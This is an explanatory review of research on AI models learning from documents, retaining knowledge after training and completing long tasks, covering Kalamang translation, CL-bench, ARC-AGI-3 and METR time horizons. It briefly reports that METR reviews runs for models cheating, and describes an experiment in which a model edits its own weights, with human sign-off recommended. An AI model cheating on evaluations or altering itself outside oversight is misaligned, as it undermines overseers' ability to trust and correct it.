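Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, is almost absent from the internet. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put material from a grammar of Kalamang into a model's prompt, then asked for translations to and from English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the rest of the material was a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Few models could then fit the whole grammar in a prompt, so the test also included excerpts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

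The original score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could fit the whole book in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

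The model seemed to have learned a language from a single reading. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned the comparison with a human. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person might have learned from them while translating. In Google's comparison, someone not fluent in Kalamang rated both their own translations and the model's.

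Aycock and colleagues also divided the book into its grammar explanations and its examples, which are translated sentences, phrases and words. The examples make up only 18% of the text. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of the model, and scored its translations with chrF++, which also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
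|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but laying out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis, cut the difference to 0.7. The scores closely followed how many of the words in the test sentences appeared anywhere in the prompt. That may also be why the explanations alone did better than an empty prompt, since they mention many Kalamang words.

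The researchers then trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse into English. So on this test, Gemini gained little that a conventional program couldn't get from a list of translated sentences.

However, translating short sentences depends more on vocabulary than on grammar, and the book's author wrote it for linguists, not learners. Aycock and colleagues therefore tested Gemini on a task that relies more on grammar, labelling each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. Gemini labelled 45.4% of the parts correctly with the examples and 40.1% with the whole book. It did best, at 46.1%, with the examples plus a standardized list of grammatical features, such as word order. The model could apparently make some use of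 grammatical rules in this format, though they added only 0.7 percentage points to the score with examples alone.

The experiment is good evidence that a high translation score does not show that a model has understood a book. It is much weaker evidence about what models can do now, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was weak by 2026 standards. Models that reason at length before answering have a better chance of applying a written rule, because they can write out each step and attend to it later. Results on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples support this. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version of these puzzles, from 2019. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on that version and 95.8% on the harder second version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

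### Learning rules from documents

Most subjects involve more than vocabulary. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or adapt 500 sets of documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen before. One set describes the legal system of an invented country, and its tasks ask the model to decide cases under that country's laws. Others contain the manual for a new product or data from an experiment. Models could solve fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks without the documents, so the test measures learning from the material supplied.

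Given the documents, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the average for ten models was 17.2%. Those figures are from February 2026 and are probably out of date. They also make the models look worse than they were, because a task has 16.6 criteria on average and an answer must meet every one. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 91.7% of the time would solve only 24% of the tasks (0.917^16.6), although 92% would be a good exam mark for a student. The main results don't include a score for people.

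GPT-5.1 ignored information in the documents in 55% of its failures and misapplied information in 62%, and many answers did both. In one task, the documents described the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user demanded an urgent flight using a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command, but its alternative plan left out the legally required airspace request and didn't specify which drone to send. About a third of GPT-5.1's failures included formatting errors, which have more to do with following instructions than with learning.

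*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its documents, mostly to explicit statements. The models had the information they needed, but twelve existing methods for helping them use it brought only limited gains.

Models were better at applying stated rules than at working out a rule from data. On tasks with experimental data, observations or simulations, GPT-5.1's score fell to 18.1%. Within law, GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks about applying regulations, which resemble looking something up in a reference manual. Models did much worse when they had to advise a client by weighing evidence and principles. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on those tasks.

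### Learning rules by trial and error

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without documents, and the scoring rewards players who work out the rules in few actions. If the median person who finished a level needed *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total. Thinking time does not affect the score.

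By late 2026 the leading models scored at or near the maximum. The first column in the table below gives the scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The second column gives the scores from ARC Prize's general results table.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Score in ARC Prize's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
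| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. It found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Smaller models mostly did not understand the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

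People often fail at these games. ARC Prize calls them all solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The complaint on the forum where momom2 reviewed the test was that its scoring guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones. The capped score does hide superhuman results, but the raw action counts show that Astra did better than the typical successful player.

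The games are weaker evidence about learning from textbooks. People usually finished a game or gave up within ten minutes, and the rules of a game would fit on a page. A first course in chemistry introduces hundreds of concepts, many of which can be understood only in terms of others.

The form of the material also makes a large difference. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. Given the screen as a grid of numbers, the model used more than 200 actions and failed. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. Given a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but won in 6 actions after Banwait added a written explanation of the objects and rules. Unlike Gemini with the Kalamang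 grammar, it benefited from the explanation. Banwait ran the comparison of forms only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a difference between 6 actions and more than 200 is unlikely to be chance.

### What fails as the context fills

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters if each cell takes one, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. In a long game, the model would lose the record of the experiments from which it had learned the rules.

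Models also get worse as their input gets longer, even when all the text is still in context, which researchers call context rot. In CL-bench, every model shown did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and the longest. Longer documents may contain harder tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

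*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by hiding a fact among up to 32,000 tokens of other text and measuring a model's attention to it. Statements in the same format as the fact drew attention away from it, but neutral text did no harm at any length.

Applying the attention formula to invented numbers shows why. If the fact's match with the query scores 15 points higher than each neutral token's, the fact gets 1/(1 + 32,000 × e⁻¹⁵), or 99%, of the attention among 32,000 neutral tokens. If there are instead 1,000 similar statements that each score only 4 points lower than the fact, its share is 1/(1 + 1,000 × e⁻⁴), or about 5%.

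The model in this experiment had only 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones may be better at telling similar statements apart. But if the result holds for them, textbooks would be hard to learn from. A grammar contains a thousand example sentences in the same format, and a legal code has page after page of provisions that differ by a few words. Deleting irrelevant pages might not help much, because the text that interferes with learning looks relevant.

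Large models can also stop searching too early when they gather the material themselves. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four leading models on long searches. Well before the context window was full, they often gave up or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, even on easy questions they were capable of answering. Methods that shortened the context helped, mainly by getting the models to keep searching. A larger window would not fix this, because the models have not forgotten anything.

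### Compared with a student

A model that reads a book once keeps a key and a value for every token and can consult all of them for each token of its answer, whereas a student who closes the book keeps only what they understood or memorized. The Kalamang test and CL-bench are therefore open-book exams in which the candidate can search the whole book instantly. ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold is closer to a closed-book exam with notes, and the leading models lose 16 to 48 points on it.

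A model reads far faster than a person. A student reading 250 words a minute would need more than six hours to read the Kalamang grammar, while a model can process it within about a minute. The model's cost advantage is less certain. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

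Depth of understanding is harder to compare between models and people. When Aycock and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words in Kalamang sentences and asked Gemini to pick the original, giving it the book improved its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. In English, it was right every time. A person who had learned a chapter on word order should notice many of these swaps, but nobody gave the same questions to a person who had read the book. Students also normally reread a text and do exercises before an exam.

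The evidence on transfer is mixed. In ARC-AGI-3, the leading models reuse rules from early levels when later levels combine them, but this is transfer within one small world. CL-bench's results for legal advice suggest that models from early 2026 often failed to apply new principles to a messy case. The best models now seem able to learn a small system of rules in one session, sometimes more efficiently than people, but no one has directly tested whether they can learn a subject this way.

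### A fairer exam

The textbook exam described earlier would test this directly, especially if its questions drew on several chapters at once. The subject could be invented, like CL-bench's legal systems, but writing the textbook would take experts a long time. They spent about 20 hours on each set of CL-bench documents, and those documents averaged only about 10,000 tokens per task.

Students and models would take the exam under two conditions, one with the book and one with only a few pages of their own notes. For the second, the evaluators would remove the book from the model's context window. A model that matched the students when both had the book but fell far behind when both had only notes would be good at consulting a text without having learned much from it. Both groups should have the same limit on the length of their notes, or the model could copy out most of the book.

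The evaluators should also prepare one version of the book without its explanations and another without its worked examples. If the students scored much lower without the explanations and the model only slightly lower, the model would be relying on examples, as Gemini did with Kalamang. A third version could include chapters from a rival system with similar but conflicting rules, to test whether competing material harms the best models as much as it harmed the small one.

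Testing a current model on a newly published grammar of another language with few speakers would be better than repeating the Kalamang experiment. The repeat would be easy, but the Kalamang grammar and many papers about it have been online for years, so a high score might partly reflect training.

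## Can a model keep what it learns after training?

A model loses what it learns from its context window once that context is gone. To keep it, someone has to either save it as text the model can reread or train it into the weights. The model learned nearly everything else it knows through training, but training takes far more material than a child needs to learn.

### The gap in sample efficiency

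Recordings of small children suggest that they hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Even at 7 million, a child has heard only 84 million words by the age of 12, which researchers usually round up to 100 million. Meta trained its model Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about 1.33 tokens per word, 100 million words come to 133 million tokens, so the ratio is

15,000,000,000,000 / 133,000,000 ≈ 113,000

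Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 270,000 times as much language as the child heard. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models are trained on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children hear.

One objection is that children also take in data through sight. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text in the largest training sets. But most of those bytes are repetitive, since one second of looking at a kitchen wall is much like the next. Children blind from birth also learn to speak roughly as well as other children, sometimes after a slight delay, so vision can't explain how children learn language from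 so many fewer words than models.

Amodei's evolutionary objection is stronger for grammar than for vocabulary. Evolution might have prepared children to expect nouns and verbs, but they still have to learn individual words, such as "invoice".

The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that models learn a wider range of subjects than any child. Llama 3 learned law, medicine, programming and several languages from its 15 trillion tokens.

 

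It is therefore fairer to compare people and models on a single subject. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on at most 100 million words. The best entries in the first year did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on trillions of words, so the larger models must use most of those words to learn other things. But the BabyLM entries went over the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. The figure of 113,000 overstates the gap for any single subject, but models still learn much less than people from each exposure, and an employee encounters most things at work only once.

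### Why one reading leaves so little in the weights

Suppose a model trains once on a sentence that names a firm's auditor as Halvorsen. Gradient descent makes that name slightly more likely after those words. If *p* is the name's probability, one step raises its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by about *η*(1 − *p*), where *η* is the effective step size. With invented but reasonable numbers, a starting probability of 0.1% and a step size of 0.05, the model must train on the sentence about 160 times before the name reaches 50%. A larger step would teach the name faster but would degrade whatever else depends on the same weights.

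A model may be able to recite a sentence but not use it to answer questions. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each containing six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. A model trained several hundred times on a single biography of each person could repeat the biographies, but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to about 97% when each person had five versions that varied in wording and sentence order.

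Their explanation is that a model trained on only one version of each biography links the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the order of the sentences varies, only the person's name reliably predicts the employer. In 2024 the same two researchers found that a model stored about two bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after seeing it 100 times.

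These were small models trained only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including varied biographies of some people made facts about the others much easier to retrieve, and commercial models are trained on text about millions of people, worded in many different ways. A commercial model therefore probably needs fewer exposures than the experiment implies, though probably still more than one.

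### How new lessons damage old ones

A model with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts *y* = *ax* + *bz* and has learned, with both weights at 1, that the inputs (1, 1) give 2. A developer then trains it only on a new example, in which (1, 0) gives 3. Gradient descent raises *a* to 3 but doesn't change *b*, because *b* has no effect when *z* is zero. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer for (1, 1) is 4. Setting *b* to −1 would fit both examples, and training on a mixture of the two would find that solution, but training on the new example alone never will.

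A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to a number lost that skill while learning to add two. In *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning*, Erden and Faltings attribute this loss to the network's individual units, which do not retain their past responses when gradient descent changes the weights. Their alternative design retains those responses without storing old examples, but it needs more computation. So far they have tested it on a simple simulated environment and on handwritten digits.

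Developers of large models mostly use less radical defences. They can mix old training data with the new, which is the cure for the two-weight model. They can also penalize changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds to the error the term

(λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

where *w*ᵢ\* is a weight's old value, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too high, the model learns nothing new.

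A third defence leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A matrix *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 16.8 million numbers. The usual kind of adapter replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices that might hold 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that such adapters learn less than full training but also forget less. Adapters suit companies with many customers, because a thousand customers could share one copy of a trillion-weight model and have an adapter each. A private copy of the model would take up about a terabyte per customer, at one byte per weight.

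Bing Liu, the textbook author, now doubts that forgetting is such an obstacle. *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, the abstract of a talk by Liu, says that strong foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) can reach the theoretical upper bounds for continual learning. The usual upper bound is the accuracy of a model trained on all the tasks at once. One method from Liu's group gets close to it by freezing the foundation model and storing a statistical summary of each new category. This would suit a bank that keeps adding categories of customer complaint, because the foundation model already represents complaints well. The same reasoning doesn't apply to learning how the bank decides which complaints to settle.

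### Notes and files

Saving notes to a file doesn't make a model forget what it has already learned, because its weights don't change. ChatGPT's memory feature, introduced in 2024, saved short statements about a user and put them into the context window of later conversations. Agents can do this on a larger scale by combining short memories with stored files, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes.

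The best test of how well this works is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays the first five days of a board game's wilderness campaign ten times. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized it. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play this part once. Players can achieve up to 21 objectives, which they have to discover for themselves. Only the better of the last two games counts, so the first eight are for practice. Whenever the conversation grows past a limit, usually 250,000 tokens, software replaces it with a summary. The model can carry specific lessons forward only in that summary and in its notes.

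A high score in this game doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, because a stronger model may start out better. Epoch AI therefore also runs each model with two games and no practice, and subtracts that score from the ten-game score. In mid-2026 the differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over the ten games.

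The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, of whom 13 finished, and measured their improvement from their first two games to their last two. The participants knew the early games wouldn't count, so they may have explored more and scored lower in them, which would inflate their gains. The transcripts suggest they tried hard from the beginning, so the effect is probably small.

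Generality Labs, which audited an early version of the test, found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. It suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. It did try 18 games instead of ten, but the extra practice made little difference. If that is still true of the newest models, their notes stop helping after a while, whereas people can need dozens of games to master the game.

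Results from office-like work are older and worse. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which simulates a trainee's job, found that agents were poor at drawing general lessons from experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to the CL-bench of the previous section, arranges 301 tasks in six sequences so that earlier tasks contain lessons for later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 when it kept the earlier tasks in its context window and 0.185 when it worked through Claude Code, which also cost more. The average gain from experience was 0.241 in both cases. At least for models of that generation, elaborate memory software worked no better than keeping the original experience in context.

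Yu Su (2026) argues in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* that agents will need both outside memory and changes to their weights. Su is a professor at Ohio State University and runs NeoCognition, a company that works on continual learning, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He reasons that experts notice different things from novices. An expert who opens a huge bug report sees at once which parts are likely to matter, while a novice with a hundred pages of notes must first work out which page applies. Su calls a very capable model without this kind of learning the "world's smartest novice". The argument is plausible, but a model can search a hundred pages in seconds, so its handicap may mostly be the extra computation it needs.

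### Training on many versions of one text

If a model needs to see a fact in many wordings, as Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests, another model can write them. Zitong Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 and called it synthetic continued pretraining. They started with 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens in total. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how they were related, two or three at a time. A text with 30 such items has 435 pairs to write about. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original texts.

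The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on this material and gave it multiple-choice questions without the texts. Its score rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts alone slightly lowered its score. A version that could look up passages during the test scored 60.4%, so training on this material produced about 80% of the improvement that came with looking up passages.

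The user supplied one copy of each text, but training used hundreds of versions of each fact, so whether this is learning from one exposure depends on which we count. Students do something similar when they go over a chapter in their heads, explain it to friends and make up examples. If a system could read a manual in the afternoon and pass an exam on it the next morning without the manual, an employer wouldn't care how many versions it had written overnight. However, the versions can't supply anything that the model writing them missed in the original, and they repeat its misunderstandings 350 times.

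SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, trains a model to write its own study material. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications. A copy of the model then trains on that text and answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of writing that led to the best answers. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about new passages, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

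So models can get better at teaching themselves, but SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier ones got worse. The model also needed questions with known answers to learn how to write its own training material, and few workplaces keep lists of such questions.

*Cartridges*, the source of the Kalamang details in the previous section, describes a method between keeping notes and changing the model's weights. It has a model make up conversations about a long document and uses them to train a compact set of keys and values, which the model loads in place of the document. In the experiments, this worked about as well as having the whole text in the context window and used roughly a fortieth of the memory. The model's own weights don't change, so it can't forget what it already knew, but each document needs its own training run.

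### Parts that learn at different speeds

A memory with a single learning speed has to compromise between learning new items quickly and retaining old ones, which Su calls the trade-off between reliability and plasticity. Suppose the memory moves a fraction *η* of the way towards each new item. If *η* is one half, a single exposure stores an item at 50% strength, but its strength falls to 0.05% after ten unrelated items. If *η* is one thousandth, a single exposure stores the item at only 0.1% strength, but nearly all of that remains after ten unrelated items.

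Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in late 2025, describes a model whose parts update at different rates. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every token, while the weights never change after training. Google's design, called Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at intervals between these two extremes. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand, so a detail that lasts a whole conversation may reach the slower block before the faster one loses it.

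In tests, Hope predicted text and found facts in long inputs better than ordinary models of similar size. However, the models had only around a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests covered long documents, not weeks of work. The design also addresses forgetting more directly than it does slow learning. A block that updates slowly still needs either repeated exposure or a way to recognize that a single event, such as a warning never to email a certain client, should cause a large change.

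### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in changing a model's weights without gradient descent. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had access to its own weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. In each session the model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. It could write a program that changed its weights, then compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked every form of training.

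In an early session, the model's report on itself showed that 80.5% of its answers had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and found a direction in which they differed. Its first edits, to a late layer, made its results worse. It then weakened that direction by 5% in an early layer, which raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3% with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

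Later sessions added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems, each answered eight times. It added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of earlier text, and the setting helps control how quickly that summary fades. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated one sentence 549 times without answering.

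The edit did improve a skill, and the edited model takes no more compute to run. But this is not learning from one exposure, because the model found the edit by testing on graded practice problems. The model already knew the mathematics and had trouble finishing, so the edit removed an obstacle without adding knowledge. Adding the same number to every layer could not store the contents of a manual. The sessions also did not build on one another, since each began with the original weights. Accuracy rose with each submitted edit, but any three improvements of different sizes would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

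In the more surprising repair experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Given the same tools, models with 4 and 9 billion weights failed to repair the copy, and broke themselves when they tried to improve. If this skill keeps growing with size, larger models may be able to make more specific changes, perhaps adding new facts.

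A company that let its models change this way would also have to retest them after every change. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating each new version for safety and having a person confirm it before use. This is practical for one model updated a few times a year, but much less so for a million private versions that change every night.

### What would settle the question

Existing tests are often poor measures of learning after training. According to AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of a conference talk by a researcher named Asawa, they don't always require a system to learn from little data, and remembering a fact doesn't show that the system's work has improved. It is also hard to find tasks that are new to a model trained on most of the internet.

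A better test would add weight updates to the comparison suggested earlier between an agent with notes and a fresh copy. Three copies of one agent would work for a month at a company whose records have never been public. One would keep notes, another would update its weights every night, and the third would do both. A month later they would do new jobs at the same company, alongside people hired when the agents started and a fresh copy with access to the company's files. The copy that only updated its weights would have no notes to read.

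The evaluators should record how often each lesson came up during the month. If an agent applied lessons it had met once nearly as well as those it had met twenty times, and people showed a similar pattern, it would have learned from one exposure in the sense that matters to an employer. Some lessons, such as the rule for approving refunds, should change halfway through, to test whether an agent that remembers both versions can tell which is current. Afterwards the agents should repeat the mathematics, coding and safety tests they took before the month began, to show whether, and by how much, the new knowledge had lowered their scores.

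If the copy with notes matched the people, the only reasons to change the weights would be convenience and price. If only the copy with notes fell behind, that would be strong evidence that notes can't replace the kind of memory people have. If the copy that updated its weights fell behind too, slow learning would be a more likely cause than forgetting.

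## How long a task can AI systems finish?

To compare dozens of models over several years, researchers mostly use the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. METR gives people and models the same tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from ones like looking up a fact on Google to ones that take a person up to 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task must be impossible to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task. A typical long task is debugging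 a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people usually attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so two successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Because these people have never seen the project before, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

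METR then runs each model six times on every task, which makes about a thousand runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results.

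### Horizons at higher reliability

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, and take 0.6 as an illustrative value of *β*. Since σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is ln 4, or 1.39, the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, doublings below 40 hours:

40 / 2^2.31 ≈ 8 hours

This model would finish half of the tasks that take a person a week and four-fifths of those that take a day.

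In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simpler formula, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time completes 80-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Its 80% horizon is about 13 hours and its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a model with a 1% error rate, which had an even chance of completing 69 steps.

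The table compares the two formulas for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve, *β* = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 22% | 6% |
| 1,000 hours (six work months) | 6% | 1 in 34 million |

The two kinds of curve give similar estimates for tasks of up to a week but completely different ones for tasks of six months, so results on short tasks do little to help researchers choose between them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds to models' results on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. The rankings of the models agreed closely, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

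Ord has since abandoned the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute. If it declines, an agent that gets through the first day of a project without failing is less likely to fail on the second day than it was on the first.

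Zhao shows that a horizon curve cannot establish that agents get more reliable as they work through a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Average success falls by 28% over the first 10 hours of task length but by only 7% between 100 and 110 hours. The decline slows because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, even though neither kind's failure rate changes. By Zhao's quick check, a mixture of constant failure rates could have produced the whole curve if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. In this example, it is just under a quarter.

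Both readings also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this by giving the small model Qwen3-8B chains of simple sums, where each answer feeds into the next. When a chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48. Chains of sums are very different from software projects, but if large agents have the same weakness, a low error rate on short tasks will make long ones look easier than they are.

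A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if the model had a 50% chance of success on every task. In that case, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, the figure is about 66%. Someone would still have to recognize the successful attempt.

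The 80% figure is less certain than the 50% one. METR (2026) warned in a note on the method's limitations that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimates the error in these horizons at an order of magnitude. The figure depends heavily on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length.

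### Difficulty, not hours of running

The hours in a 40-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR uses human time to measure how difficult a task is. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

An AI system can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. An agent stuck in a loop can run for a week without finishing a one-hour task. The 88-hour run in which a system solved a Millennium Prize problem can't be placed on METR's scale, because no person had ever solved that problem and so there is no human time to compare it with.

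A model with a horizon of 1,000 hours might not be able to pursue a goal for six months. It could finish a 1,000-hour programming task in a few weeks, without having to wait for a customer's reply or change its plan because a competitor cut prices.

### From an hour to a work week

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that how long a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Models then succeeded on almost 100% of tasks that took people less than four minutes, and on below 10% of tasks that took them more than about four hours. Since 2019 the best horizon had doubled about every seven months.

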